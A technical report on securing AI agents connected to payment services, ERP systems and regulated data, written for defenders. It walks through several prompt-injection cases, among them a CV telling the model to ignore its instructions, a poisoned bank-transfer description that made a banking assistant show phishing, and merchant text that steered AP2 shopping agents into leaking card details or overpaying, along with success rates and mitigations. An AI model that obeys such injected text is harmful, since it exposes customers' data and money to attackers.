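# Trust boundaries for AI agents connected to payment systems, ERP and regulated data

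## What is a trust boundary, and where does an agent create one?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over many steps. Companies now connect agents to payment services, enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems and cloud stores of regulated data. An ERP system holds a company's accounts and its records of purchases, suppliers, stock and staff. Regulated data, such as card numbers, health records and personal details, must be handled according to law or binding industry rules. An agent with these connections can read a supplier's invoice, compare it with the purchase order and pay it. But it also reads text written by strangers, and the permissions it needs to pay genuine invoices also let it pay false ones. Most of the ideas security engineers use to think about this problem are older than language models.

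*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fifty papers on agent security, lists the parts of an agent system: a language model that plans the steps, tools that change things outside the model, a memory that lasts from one task to the next, permission to act on a real machine or cloud account, and a way for outside developers to add tools. When the model's output names a tool, the surrounding software turns that output into a tool call, which is a request to another system with named arguments. A call to a payment tool might include a payee and an amount.

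The common standard for these calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connector that every new data source had required. By July 2026 the project behind MCP was reporting close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the connector directory for its Claude models lists more than 950 MCP servers, and firms supporting the standard include the accounting-software company Intuit.

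*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, traces a request from a person to a tool and back. The person types the request into an application, which passes it to the model. The model outputs a structured request, which a client library translates into an MCP message. An MCP server matches the message to one of its tools. The tool does the work, and the result travels back along the same path, where it can become part of what the model reads before its next step. The model chooses which tool to call, and the specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled". The page recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

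### One stream of text

The model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The application builds this sequence by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the description of each tool and the email that the agent has just opened. The model then predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time. Developers can put markers around the email to show that it is only data, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and nothing in how the model works forces it to treat the email as data.

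This leaves room for indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in data an agent will read, intending the model to act on it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter will give the CV to the model.

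David C's article is largely a warning against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, a similar attack that security engineers already know how to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a careless program passes it to the database as part of a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with gaps in it and the user's text separately. The database engine then fills the gaps without interpreting their contents as a command. This works because a database engine already handles commands and data differently. A language model has no such division for a programmer to enforce, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a cure of this kind. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read the fourth-quarter financial documents and email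 a summary. The model processes the user's sentence and the contents of the PDF identically.

### Two boundaries at every connection

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, so something has to check them. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave a picture that still fits, in which each object that needs protection has a wall around it, with a door and a guard who knows which users may come in.

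When a company connects an agent to one of its systems, it creates two trust boundaries. Text that outsiders may have written reaches the model at the inbound boundary, and the model's output becomes an action taken with real credentials at the outbound boundary.

Tool descriptions cross the inbound boundary too, along with emails and documents. The model reads them, and a third party may have written them. The NSA paper describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted MCP server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious MCP server. The malicious server's tool descriptions alone made the assistant's software expose WhatsApp messages without notifying the user. To avoid suspicion, the server had advertised a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use.

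The outbound boundary is easier to guard than the inbound one because it is narrower. An inbound check has to predict how a passage of prose will affect a model, whereas an outbound check can use ordinary code to compare a tool name and a few values with a list. The outbound check still has to cover the right part of the message. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages sent over the web have had to carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can allow or refuse the call without opening the message body. In the MCP project's own sample request, the arguments are in the body. A gateway that reads only the header can therefore block all payments, but it cannot distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a thief.

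Rajagopalan and Rao make finer distinctions, separating prompts, tools, data and context, which is the running record of earlier steps. Prompts, data and context all bring text to the model, but context probably still deserves its own category, because a sentence that enters at one step stays in the record and can affect the model's output many steps later.

The following example uses an invented company and invented figures to illustrate the two boundaries. A manufacturer uses an agent to handle its supplier invoices. The manufacturer receives 500 invoices a month, worth €2 million in total, or €4,000 on average, and 100 of them are for more than €5,000. The agent can read from and write to four systems: the mailbox where invoices arrive; the ERP system, whose supplier master records hold each supplier's identity and bank details; a payment service with a limit of €500,000 a day; and cloud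 storage with 40,000 staff and customer files.

| System | What outsiders can write into it | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Emails and attachments, from anyone who has the address | Read every message; send mail in the company's name |
| ERP system | Invoice text, supplier names and notes, once staff or the agent copy them in | Read orders and accounts; record invoices; change supplier master records |
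| Payment service | Reference lines and sender names on incoming payments | Read transactions; order payments of up to €500,000 a day |
| Cloud storage | Documents that suppliers and customers upload or share | Read all 40,000 files; save, change and share files |

Every cell in the middle column is filled. Outsiders have no login to the ERP system, but their words still enter it because the invoice department copies text from invoices into the accounts. The payment limit is also looser than it may look, because it allows a quarter of a normal month's spending to leave in one day.

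### The confused deputy

The guard at an outbound boundary can work exactly as designed and still allow harm. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, gave this failure its name. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler and the billing records were both in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler write to a file in SYSX to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, so they gave it permission to write to files in that directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system,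 which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it was running on the customer's behalf. A deputy here is a program that uses its authority for others, and a confused deputy is one tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy attributed the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate.

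Hardy found problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people might have legitimate access there. Rejecting the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for a given file, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen ANDs and ORs.

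The underlying problem is ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an action, and the system grants the request based on the program's general permissions. The compiler's licence gave it access to the billing file, regardless of who had supplied the file's name. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a coding agent has the same problem. A developer asks the agent to summarise recent bug reports on a software project. One report contains instructions to read the developer's file of cloud credentials, send the contents to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's rights over files, commands and network, so the system allows each step as an ordinary local action.

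Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may use the object named on it. A capability combines the name and the permission. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and the compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler. UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture slides give the file descriptor, a handle to one particular open file, as an example of something close to a capability in modern operating systems.

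Agents gain less from capabilities than Hardy's compiler did. The compiler was ordinary code, in which one routine wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so its programmers could give each routine the right capability. In an agent, the model's output determines whom a payment is for, and that output depends on all the text the model reads, including a stranger's email. If an agent holds one capability to pay supplier A and another to pay supplier B, injected text can still lead it to use the wrong one. The text cannot make it pay supplier C, for which it holds no capability. That is a real gain, though a smaller one than Hardy had in mind. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", whereas a programmer can repair a classical confused deputy.

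Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* applies the term "trust boundary" more narrowly, to a flaw in login procedures that lets an attacker gain access in a user's name without the user's consent.

### Who is calling, and for whom

The usual guard at the outbound boundary is a login, which tends to blur authentication and authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting that party access to something. The manufacturer's payment service does both. It confirms that a request comes from the company's agent and that the agent may pay out up to €500,000 a day. Neither check establishes why the agent sent the request. The agent uses the same credential whether it is following the clerk who set the task or a stranger whose email the model has just read, and the payment service receives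 the same kind of message in either case.

MCP's sample request contains the name of the tool, one argument, and the name and version of the client program, but no field for where the argument came from. According to the NSA paper, many MCP implementations omit even authentication, which the protocol leaves optional. The July 2026 release tightened the login, for instance by tying a client's credentials to the authority that issued them. This makes it harder for a thief to impersonate the agent, but an attacker who uses injected text doesn't need to impersonate anyone.

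Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires a system to check every access for authority, which they noted depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They meant a user or a program, but with an agent, the source that matters may be a paragraph in an attachment. Logs don't identify that source either. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the log shows only a series of tool calls that all look legitimate.

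If a login cannot separate the clerk's instructions from the stranger's, the company can still apply the principle of least privilege and limit what the agent can do for either of them. Lecture slides by Seamons (2017) quote the original wording from Jerome Saltzer's 1974 paper on the Multics operating system: every program and every privileged user should work with the least privilege the job requires. A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule to all users and gave three reasons for it. It limits the damage from an accident or error. It reduces the number of programs that hold a given privilege, so investigators have fewer to examine after a misuse. It also gives designers a basis for deciding where to put "firewalls".

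The principle assumes that somebody knows in advance what the job requires. Programmers know what a compiler needs, but an agent forms its plan as it runs, so an administrator who wants no task to fail will tend to grant it more privileges than most tasks use. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance on agents from six government agencies and listed privilege escalation among the risks (CISA, 2026). TechInformed reported that the agencies warn that an agent with too many privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

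David C relays a stricter version from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The manufacturer installed its agent to write in the ERP system and order payments. Under this rule, the agent as it stands could do neither after reading an invoice emailed by a supplier, because the supplier has no right to do those things.

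## What can go wrong where an agent meets a payment system?

A payment service also brings in text through the reference lines on incoming payments. Someone can therefore put words into the model's input by sending a transfer of a cent or two. In April 2026, a security firm described what it had done with such a transfer at a real bank.

### A two-cent transfer

Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain how their firm, Blue41, used a €0.02 transfer to make the assistant show a phishing message. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so the article also serves as advertising. It describes a controlled demonstration and gives no success rate.

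The attacker sends the customer money and writes malicious text in the transfer's description field. This requires no malware and no access to the customer's phone. Later, the customer opens the app and asks an ordinary question, such as what their recent transactions were. The assistant's software fetches the records, including the attacker's transfer, and adds them to the model's input. The model's reply then follows the attacker's text. In the demonstration, the reply looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

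This phishing message appeared inside the bank's own app, so it didn't have to imitate the bank as an ordinary phishing email does. It could also mention real transactions, because the model had just read them. The attack didn't require the assistant to have permission to move money, since a customer who believed the message might hand over the login details a thief needs.

Bunq had put filters on the assistant. They flagged a crude injection with high confidence, but Blue41's description resembled ordinary transaction data and contained none of the stock phrases that such filters look for. Vissers and Van hamme attribute the failure to the filters checking the text in isolation. The description became dangerous only when the software combined it with a customer's question and the model wrote a reply.

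Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a related attack on a banking assistant. The firm used an uploaded PDF to make the chat window display web code the firm had supplied. It then tried the reference text of a bank transfer, which is limited to 140 characters in Europe's SEPA payment system. Here too, milder phrasing was less likely to trigger the safeguards than a direct order.

Blue41 discussed several fixes with Bunq: keeping transaction text out of the model's input when the task doesn't need it, separating data clearly from instructions, restricting the links the assistant can show, and watching for unusual replies. Blue41 and Bunq then confirmed that Bunq's changes had stopped the attack, though the account does not list them. Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant*, which describes the same case without naming the bank, adds that an assistant should not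 be free to ask for login details or start sensitive processes.

Leaving out the description field is the surest of these fixes, because text that never reaches the model cannot affect it, but the agent may need that field when customers ask what a payment was for. Ordinary code can enforce a restriction on links. Separating data from instructions is harder, because the model still receives everything as one stream of text. Monitoring, which Blue41 sells, helps mainly after something has gone wrong.

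The manufacturer's agent pays supplier invoices and doesn't need the reference lines on incoming payments, so the manufacturer could use the surest fix and withhold those lines without hindering the agent's work. But the agent must still read the invoices, and unlike Bunq's assistant, it can order payments.

### How AP2 authorises a purchase

At the outbound boundary, the payment system would ideally check whether an order to pay reflects what the user wanted. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 so that agents could shop and pay in a way that merchants and payment companies can verify. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google announced the protocol's transfer in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The alliance, an industry association that writes open standards, is now developing payment specifications from the protocol in a working group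 whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. Card companies have a related project at EMVCo, the body behind the chip-card standards. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the project would let the parties to a card payment access information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles.

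| Role | Task | May a language model handle its communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the purchase and carries it out | Yes, AP2 expects it |
| Merchant | Supplies the finished checkout and checks that the agent may buy those items | Yes |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, after checking that the agent may use it | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment and checks that the credential fits this checkout | Yes |
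| Trusted surface | Shows the user what the agent wants to do and obtains consent | No |

One company can play several of these roles. Every check has to run in deterministic code, even when a model handles the surrounding conversation. The trusted surface must not contain a language model, because the user gives consent there and every later step depends on that consent.

A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy or pay. A Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers the goods. A Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network, and it covers the payee, the amount and the card or account. Both come in an open form, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed form, which authorises one finalised purchase.

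A hash ties the two closed mandates together. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second document with the same one. The merchant signs the finished checkout, with its items and prices, and both mandates carry the fingerprint of that signed file:

`checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(signed checkout)`

If anyone changes a price by even a cent, the fingerprint no longer matches, so a thief who steals a signed Payment Mandate can't use it for a different cart. The Payment Mandate contains the fingerprint but no list of goods, which protects the customer's privacy. AP2 requires a signature method with a random element so that nobody can recover the list by hashing likely carts until one matches. But without the list, the credential provider can't compare the goods with the user's request.

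When the user is present, the shopping agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the checkout. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available, chooses one, drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface. The user sees the actual purchase there and approves it. The credential provider then checks the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this payment. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, the payment goes through, and signed receipts complete the record.

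In AP2's *Flow Examples*, a user who will be absent during the purchase approves open mandates on the trusted surface in advance, and the agent then shops alone. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs the closed mandates itself. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed mandates together and check that the purchase is within the user's limits.

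AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example of an open mandate that lets an agent pay one named shop up to $200 and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds into that hour, the agent signs a closed mandate to pay the shop $199, and the payment passes.

### The limit on the loss

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells implementers to treat every model and agent as a potential attacker. It also considers injected text that leads the agent to a malicious product or a bad purchase. In that case, the merchant's signature protects the integrity of the offer, and the user's constraints keep the worst possible damage "strictly bounded".

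The merchant's signature is little help when the merchant is the attacker, because a dishonest shop can sign its own misleading listing. The claim therefore depends on the constraints. An open Payment Mandate can limit the amount, payees, payment methods and dates. It can also allow repeated use, with caps on the number of payments and their total. The code that checks these limits compares numbers and names, so it works the same way whatever the model has read. An agent system needs this kind of narrow outbound check, and it should work well where the limits are right.

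The limit has to cover the number of payments as well as their size. If an open mandate caps each payment at *c* and the verifiers accept *n* payments under it, the loss can reach *n* × *c*. Five accepted purchases under the $200 mandate in AP2's example would cost up to $1,000. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to sign a new closed mandate under the same open one until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. But that duty falls on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The credential provider, the card network and the processor "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

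Suppose the manufacturer capped each of its agent's payments at €5,000. Of its 500 monthly invoices, 400 would go through as before and 100 would wait for a person. An attacker who controlled the agent could still use up the daily limit of €500,000 with 100 payments of €5,000. A list of allowed payees or a lower daily limit would protect the manufacturer better.

Confusion over units can also make a payment limit too high. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but the short example beneath the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. The longer example correctly writes $200 as 20000, but a verifier that read this value as dollars would accept payments of up to $20,000.

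### When the attacker helps to set the limit

A constraint protects the user only if it matches what the user asked for, but the shopping agent drafts the constraints. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026), an analysis from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, constructs a purchase in which a merchant exploits this.

A user asks for one camera at no more than $50 and then leaves. Within the shopping agent, a smaller agent compares draft mandates with the user's request. It originally had to raise an alarm whenever an amount exceeded the user's limit or a restriction was missing, but a later change to its prompt allowed exceptions that the context seemed to justify. The merchant states in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The shopping agent's software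 copies the range into the open mandate and leaves out any restriction on payees. On the trusted surface, the user sees an expected price of $50 with an $80 ceiling described as a margin for checkout, and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

The merchant set the spending limit for this purchase 60% above the user's, although every signature is valid and the constraint still limits the loss. Aviv and colleagues propose that merchant text may report a price but never raise a spending limit or remove a restriction. Before anyone signs, the trusted surface should display the exact maximum, flag a missing payee restriction, and refuse any maximum above the user's limit.

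The camera purchase is one of five demonstrations in a catalogue of 48 threats. Aviv and colleagues looked at five ways of deploying AP2. In the simplest, one shopping agent deals with one merchant agent. The others give each side its own MCP server, split the agents into several smaller ones, put a marketplace in front of sellers that the buyer's agent never contacts directly, or have both sides use the same MCP server. A shared server is convenient, but if it is compromised, it can influence both the buyer's agent and the seller's.

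Eight threats scored as high-risk in at least one of these arrangements. The score is the average of a standard severity rating and a rating for agent features such as autonomy and tool use, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations rather than known crimes. Poisoned text that reaches the agent before signing scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or about 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. Half a point less on any one of the agent features would have made it a medium threat. Eight outside raters chose the same band as the original rater in 111 of 120 judgements, so the method gives consistent answers, but the number of high-risk threats depends on where the threshold is set. Repeated use of one authorisation, the weakness in the duty AP2 places on the agent, is a medium threat, scoring 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 when several agents can use the authorisation at once.

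The other four demonstrations hardly depend on misleading the model with text:

- A competitor runs a tool server with a name close to the genuine one, learns the identifiers of live transactions from misdirected requests, and uses them to operate the credential provider's tools.
- A small merchant obtains a payment token belonging to a rival's customer, because the credential provider stores every merchant's tokens together without recording whose they are.
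- A look-alike address moves a purchase from version 0.2 back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer protection against reused mandates.
- A thief with a stolen card runs a shopping agent that reports a low fraud risk and a completed identity check, and the payment companies skip the real one.

The last of these shows that AP2's code differs from its documents. The Payment Mandate page describes the risk data as signals that the trusted surface collects. According to Aviv and colleagues, the shopping agent in the reference code fills in the risk data field and can change it, and no verifier checks where the values came from.

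Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 deployment to attack, so they built their own testbed. Their demonstrations show that an attack works against a deployment with a particular weakness, but not how many real deployments will have that weakness or whether a bank's other fraud checks would catch the payment.

### Three kinds of misleading merchant text

The other substantial test used Google's own sample code, and it is easy to misread because the names of the mandates changed between versions. Papers on version 0.1 refer to an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, keep those names although they tested version 0.2. The closest equivalents are these:

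| Older name | Closest equivalent in version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Intent Mandate, the user's stated goal | Open Checkout Mandate, with any spending limits in an open Payment Mandate |
| Cart Mandate, the selected goods and prices | The merchant's signed checkout together with the closed Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate |

This line of attack goes back to *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026), which used injected text to bias a version 0.1 shopping agent's choice of product and to expose another user's data. The test had only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, and no comparison with harmless listings. A malicious user extracted the data. Louck and colleagues changed the scenario to an honest user and a dishonest merchant, who controls the free text in product listings.

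They ran the sample services unmodified on a local network with 51 fictional users. They used the sample agents' default models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Attack | Effect of the merchant's text | Model | Trials | Success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The agent looks up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (79–96%) |
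| Branded Whisper | The signed cart differs from what the shop displayed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42–69%) |
| Selection Whisper | The agent recommends the dearer of two suitable products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63–81%) |

The researchers improved the wording over three rounds against an undefended agent, which raised the rate from 32% to 60% to 90% for Vault Whisper and from 14% to 34% to 56% for Branded Whisper. An attacker would refine the wording too, so the final rates fairly measure exposure, but a merchant's first attempt would probably do worse. The Selection Whisper figure counts recommendations, not completed payments. It was 23.3% on the older Flash-Lite model, so the newer default model is considerably easier to steer.

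Vault Whisper is close to a textbook confused deputy attack. The sample agent sends an email address to the credential provider, which returns payment methods for any address it receives, much as Tymshare's operating system opened any file the compiler named. The lookup also happens before a cart exists, so there is no mandate yet and no constraint to check. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the attack still worked on the current sample code when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

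Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper both contain an order to the model, and developers can train a model to ignore orders that arrive in data. Selection Whisper instead contains a false statement, such as that the cheaper product is no longer available. Product listings are full of statements about availability, and a shopping agent that ignored them all would be useless. Selection Whisper stretches the usual definition of indirect prompt injection because its text contains no instruction. It is closer to false advertising, except that the agent reading it may buy the product without asking anyone.

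The problem also occurs outside AP2. On uAgents, a framework for autonomous agents, adding one sentence switched the shopper to the more expensive product in all 30 trials, compared with none of the 30 trials without it. Google's consumer assistant rejected a misleading sentence in all eight trials in which the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all twelve trials in which it fetched a web page containing the sentence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was among the models that resisted, recommending the promoted product in only 1.2% of trials. In some of the others, it proposed checking the stock claim with the merchant.

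### What a valid signature leaves out

A signature on a mandate shows that the holder of a particular key approved particular data, and that nobody has altered the data since. The hash ties the payment to one specific checkout. Neither records which other products the agent found, or why it passed over them. After a successful Selection Whisper, the cart contains a product the merchant really displayed, at the displayed price. All the signatures match because the false statement influenced the agent's choice before anyone signed.

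In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. If a customer complained about a steered purchase, the signatures would all be present and valid, so the record would probably favour the merchant.

Constraints could narrow the gap, but Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for users who are present builds both mandates without any. The checking code reports no violation when the list of constraints is empty. The omission follows from the protocol's design. Constraints belong to open mandates, which set limits for the agent while the user is away. A user who is present approves the finished purchase directly, so the flow has no open mandate to put limits in. Constraints therefore do not bound the loss in this mode, and the safeguard is the user's attention to the confirmation screen. That screen may show the product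 and price accurately without showing that the agent had a cheaper match.

The sample agent for absent users sets a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. To test these limits, Louck and colleagues applied AP2's own checking code to the results of attacks on 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated carts, in which the price of a $349 product had risen to $401.35. But all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item passed, because the total had not changed. In another 567 cases, the agent had switched to a more expensive product. A tight maximum rejected all of these, but a generous budget did not reject them all.

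So AP2's claim holds in a limited sense. If the user sets a tight limit and names the payees, simple code stops theft by redirection and overcharging, however badly the text has misled the model. It doesn't ensure that the user gets the right product, and it can't help with a credential lookup that happens before the mandates exist. This result was also calculated from recorded results, and nobody has yet tested the absent-user agent live against Selection Whisper.

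### A-VIP: checking the purchase against the request

Louck and colleagues propose adding AP2 Verified-Intent Protection (A-VIP) to AP2. A-VIP treats the user's signed request as a capability in Hardy's sense and checks each step towards payment against that request.

Under A-VIP, an agent looking up a credential supplies only its current session identifier, not an email address. The credential provider identifies the user from the login and returns a single-use token tied to this cart and this merchant. Text in a product listing can no longer lead the agent to request another customer's card, because the request has no field for a customer's name. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that a plain access check at the credential provider would also stop the leak. A-VIP also protects against reuse of the token elsewhere, and it makes the rule part of the protocol so that each provider doesn't have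 to remember it.

A-VIP checks the signed cart against a record of what the merchant displayed. It accepts the cart only if every item and price appears in that record, the quantity stays within the user's request, the currency matches, the total equals the sum of the lines, and the money goes to the merchant that displayed the product. These checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the study. They raise no false alarms on the attacks they cover, because they compare values instead of interpreting text and a legitimate cart matches the merchant's listing. Tax, delivery and discounts pass if they appear as separate lines that the merchant displayed or the user authorised.

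For that result, Louck and colleagues assume an honest shopping agent that records the listing correctly, whereas AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code would therefore have to record the listing, with no model in between. The result also assumes that prices stay the same between display and checkout. If an honest shop raised a price in that time, the cart would presumably fail until the agent displayed the listing again.

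A-VIP also includes a scanner for suspicious merchant text as a second line of defence. In a stress test of 50 unusual but harmless texts, it wrongly blocked 12%. When two other models rewrote the attacks to evade the scanner, 79% of the Branded Whisper texts and 17% of the Vault Whisper texts got through. These results are consistent with the failure of Bunq's filter, which also had to judge text by its wording.

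The Selection Whisper attack passes every check that compares the cart with the listing. These checks rejected none of the 68 successful attacks because each cart matched its listing. A-VIP can only refer the choice to the user. It asks for confirmation when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the request and the user has set no budget. This rule flagged all 68 purchases, but it also interrupted legitimate ones. Among 24 harmless requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, it asked for confirmation in all 16 that stated no budget and in none of the 8 that stated one.

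A false claim can raise what a user pays without exceeding their budget, so it is hard to accept Louck and colleagues' conclusion that a stated budget removes needless questions and leaves protection intact. Suppose a user allows $150 for running shoes, a suitable pair costs $100, and a false stock claim moves the agent to a pair at $140. If the budget counts as approval, nobody asks the user anything and they pay an extra $40. Elsewhere in the paper, users do confirm purchases made under a generous budget, which would catch this one but bring back the interruptions. There seems to be a trade-off between few questions and full coverage, and the choice depends on how tight a budget people are willing to set.

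The rule has acknowledged gaps. It is not triggered when the merchant prices the promoted product at or below the cheapest alternative, or when a shop bundles an unwanted accessory into a single item. It also relies on the user reading the question before agreeing.

The manufacturer has no shop listing to compare with, but it could use its purchase orders instead. Code outside the model could refuse any payment unless the payee and amount match an order that a person has approved. Text in an invoice could then no longer cause the agent to pay a stranger or to pay a supplier more than the company had agreed. But the check would rely on the orders and bank details in the ERP system, and the manufacturer's agent has permission to change supplier master records.

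## What changes when an agent can write to an ERP system?

In an ERP system, each entry becomes the basis for the next, and few people recheck the earliest entries by the time money leaves the company. A payment to a supplier normally depends on four earlier records, and different people create them.

### How a purchase becomes a payment

Before a company buys from a new supplier, its staff create a supplier master record with the supplier's name, tax number, payment terms and bank account. They usually copy these from a form the supplier filled in. A buyer then issues a purchase order stating the goods, the quantity and the price. When the delivery arrives, warehouse staff count it and enter a goods receipt. The supplier sends an invoice, and the accounts department records it.

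The ERP system then compares the order, the receipt and the invoice, a check known as the three-way match. If they agree, the invoice becomes payable on its due date. A scheduled job called the payment run collects the invoices that are due, looks up each supplier's bank account in the master record and sends the bank a list of transfers.

Suppose the manufacturer orders 100 valves at €40 each. The warehouse counts 100 valves and the invoice is for €4,000, so the match passes. An invoice for 110 valves, or for 100 valves at €44, would total €4,400 and fail unless the company allows differences that large. The match does not check the bank account.

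| Record | What outsiders supply | What later steps treat as settled |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier master record | Name, address, tax number and bank details | Whom to pay, and into which account |
| Purchase order | Descriptions and prices from the supplier's quotation | What the company agreed to buy, and for how much |
| Goods receipt | The delivery note, which staff compare with their own count | That the goods arrived |
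| Invoice | Almost everything, including free text | After the match, that the company owes the money |
| Payment run | Nothing new | That the company wants the bank to make these transfers |

Invoices for rent, electricity and legal fees often have no purchase order or goods receipt to match against, so the company depends on someone recognising the bill and approving it.

ERP systems also check individual fields. In SAP's software, some fields accept only codes from a fixed list, according to *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026). A fixed list works for currencies or countries, but a bank account number can pass format and check-digit tests and still belong to a thief.

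### Separation of duties

Companies have long protected sensitive transactions through separation of duties, the rule that no single person or program may both prepare and approve a transaction. David Clark and David Wilson used purchasing as their example in a 1987 paper that compared commercial and military computer security. If different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, the books should match reality unless some of those people conspire. Someone who can take all four steps can order goods from a fictitious company and pay for a delivery that never happens.

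Auditors turn the rule into a list of permissions that no single identity should combine. These are some common entries, applied to the manufacturer's agent:

| Permission | Conflicting permission | What someone with both could do | Does the agent have both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create or change supplier records | Release payments | Pay a fictitious supplier or divert a real one's money | Yes |
| Create or change supplier records | Record invoices | Bill the company in the name of a sham supplier | Yes |
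| Record invoices | Release payments | Record a false invoice and pay it | Yes |
| Create purchase orders | Record goods receipts | Order goods and confirm a delivery that never came | No |

Small companies sometimes accept such a conflict and have a director review every payment. The manufacturer may not know about all of its conflicts. Many companies run software that compares each user's ERP roles with the auditors' list, but this agent's power to pay comes from the payment service, so a scan of ERP roles would find only the conflict between supplier records and invoices.

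The "No" in the last row gives less protection than it seems to. An invented invoice would fail the three-way match because the agent can't create a purchase order or a goods receipt. But the agent can also instruct the payment service directly, and nothing requires those payments to pass the match.

Separation of duties mainly guards against dishonest or careless staff. A clerk with conflicting permissions has to decide to steal, and risks dismissal and prosecution, but an agent with the same permissions can be led into a fraudulent transaction by malicious instructions in text it reads.

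### Why two agents may not restore the separation

The manufacturer could divide the work between an invoice agent and a payment agent, each with its own login. A role scan would then find fewer conflicts, but the separation would be real only if the payment agent had an independent basis for deciding what to pay.

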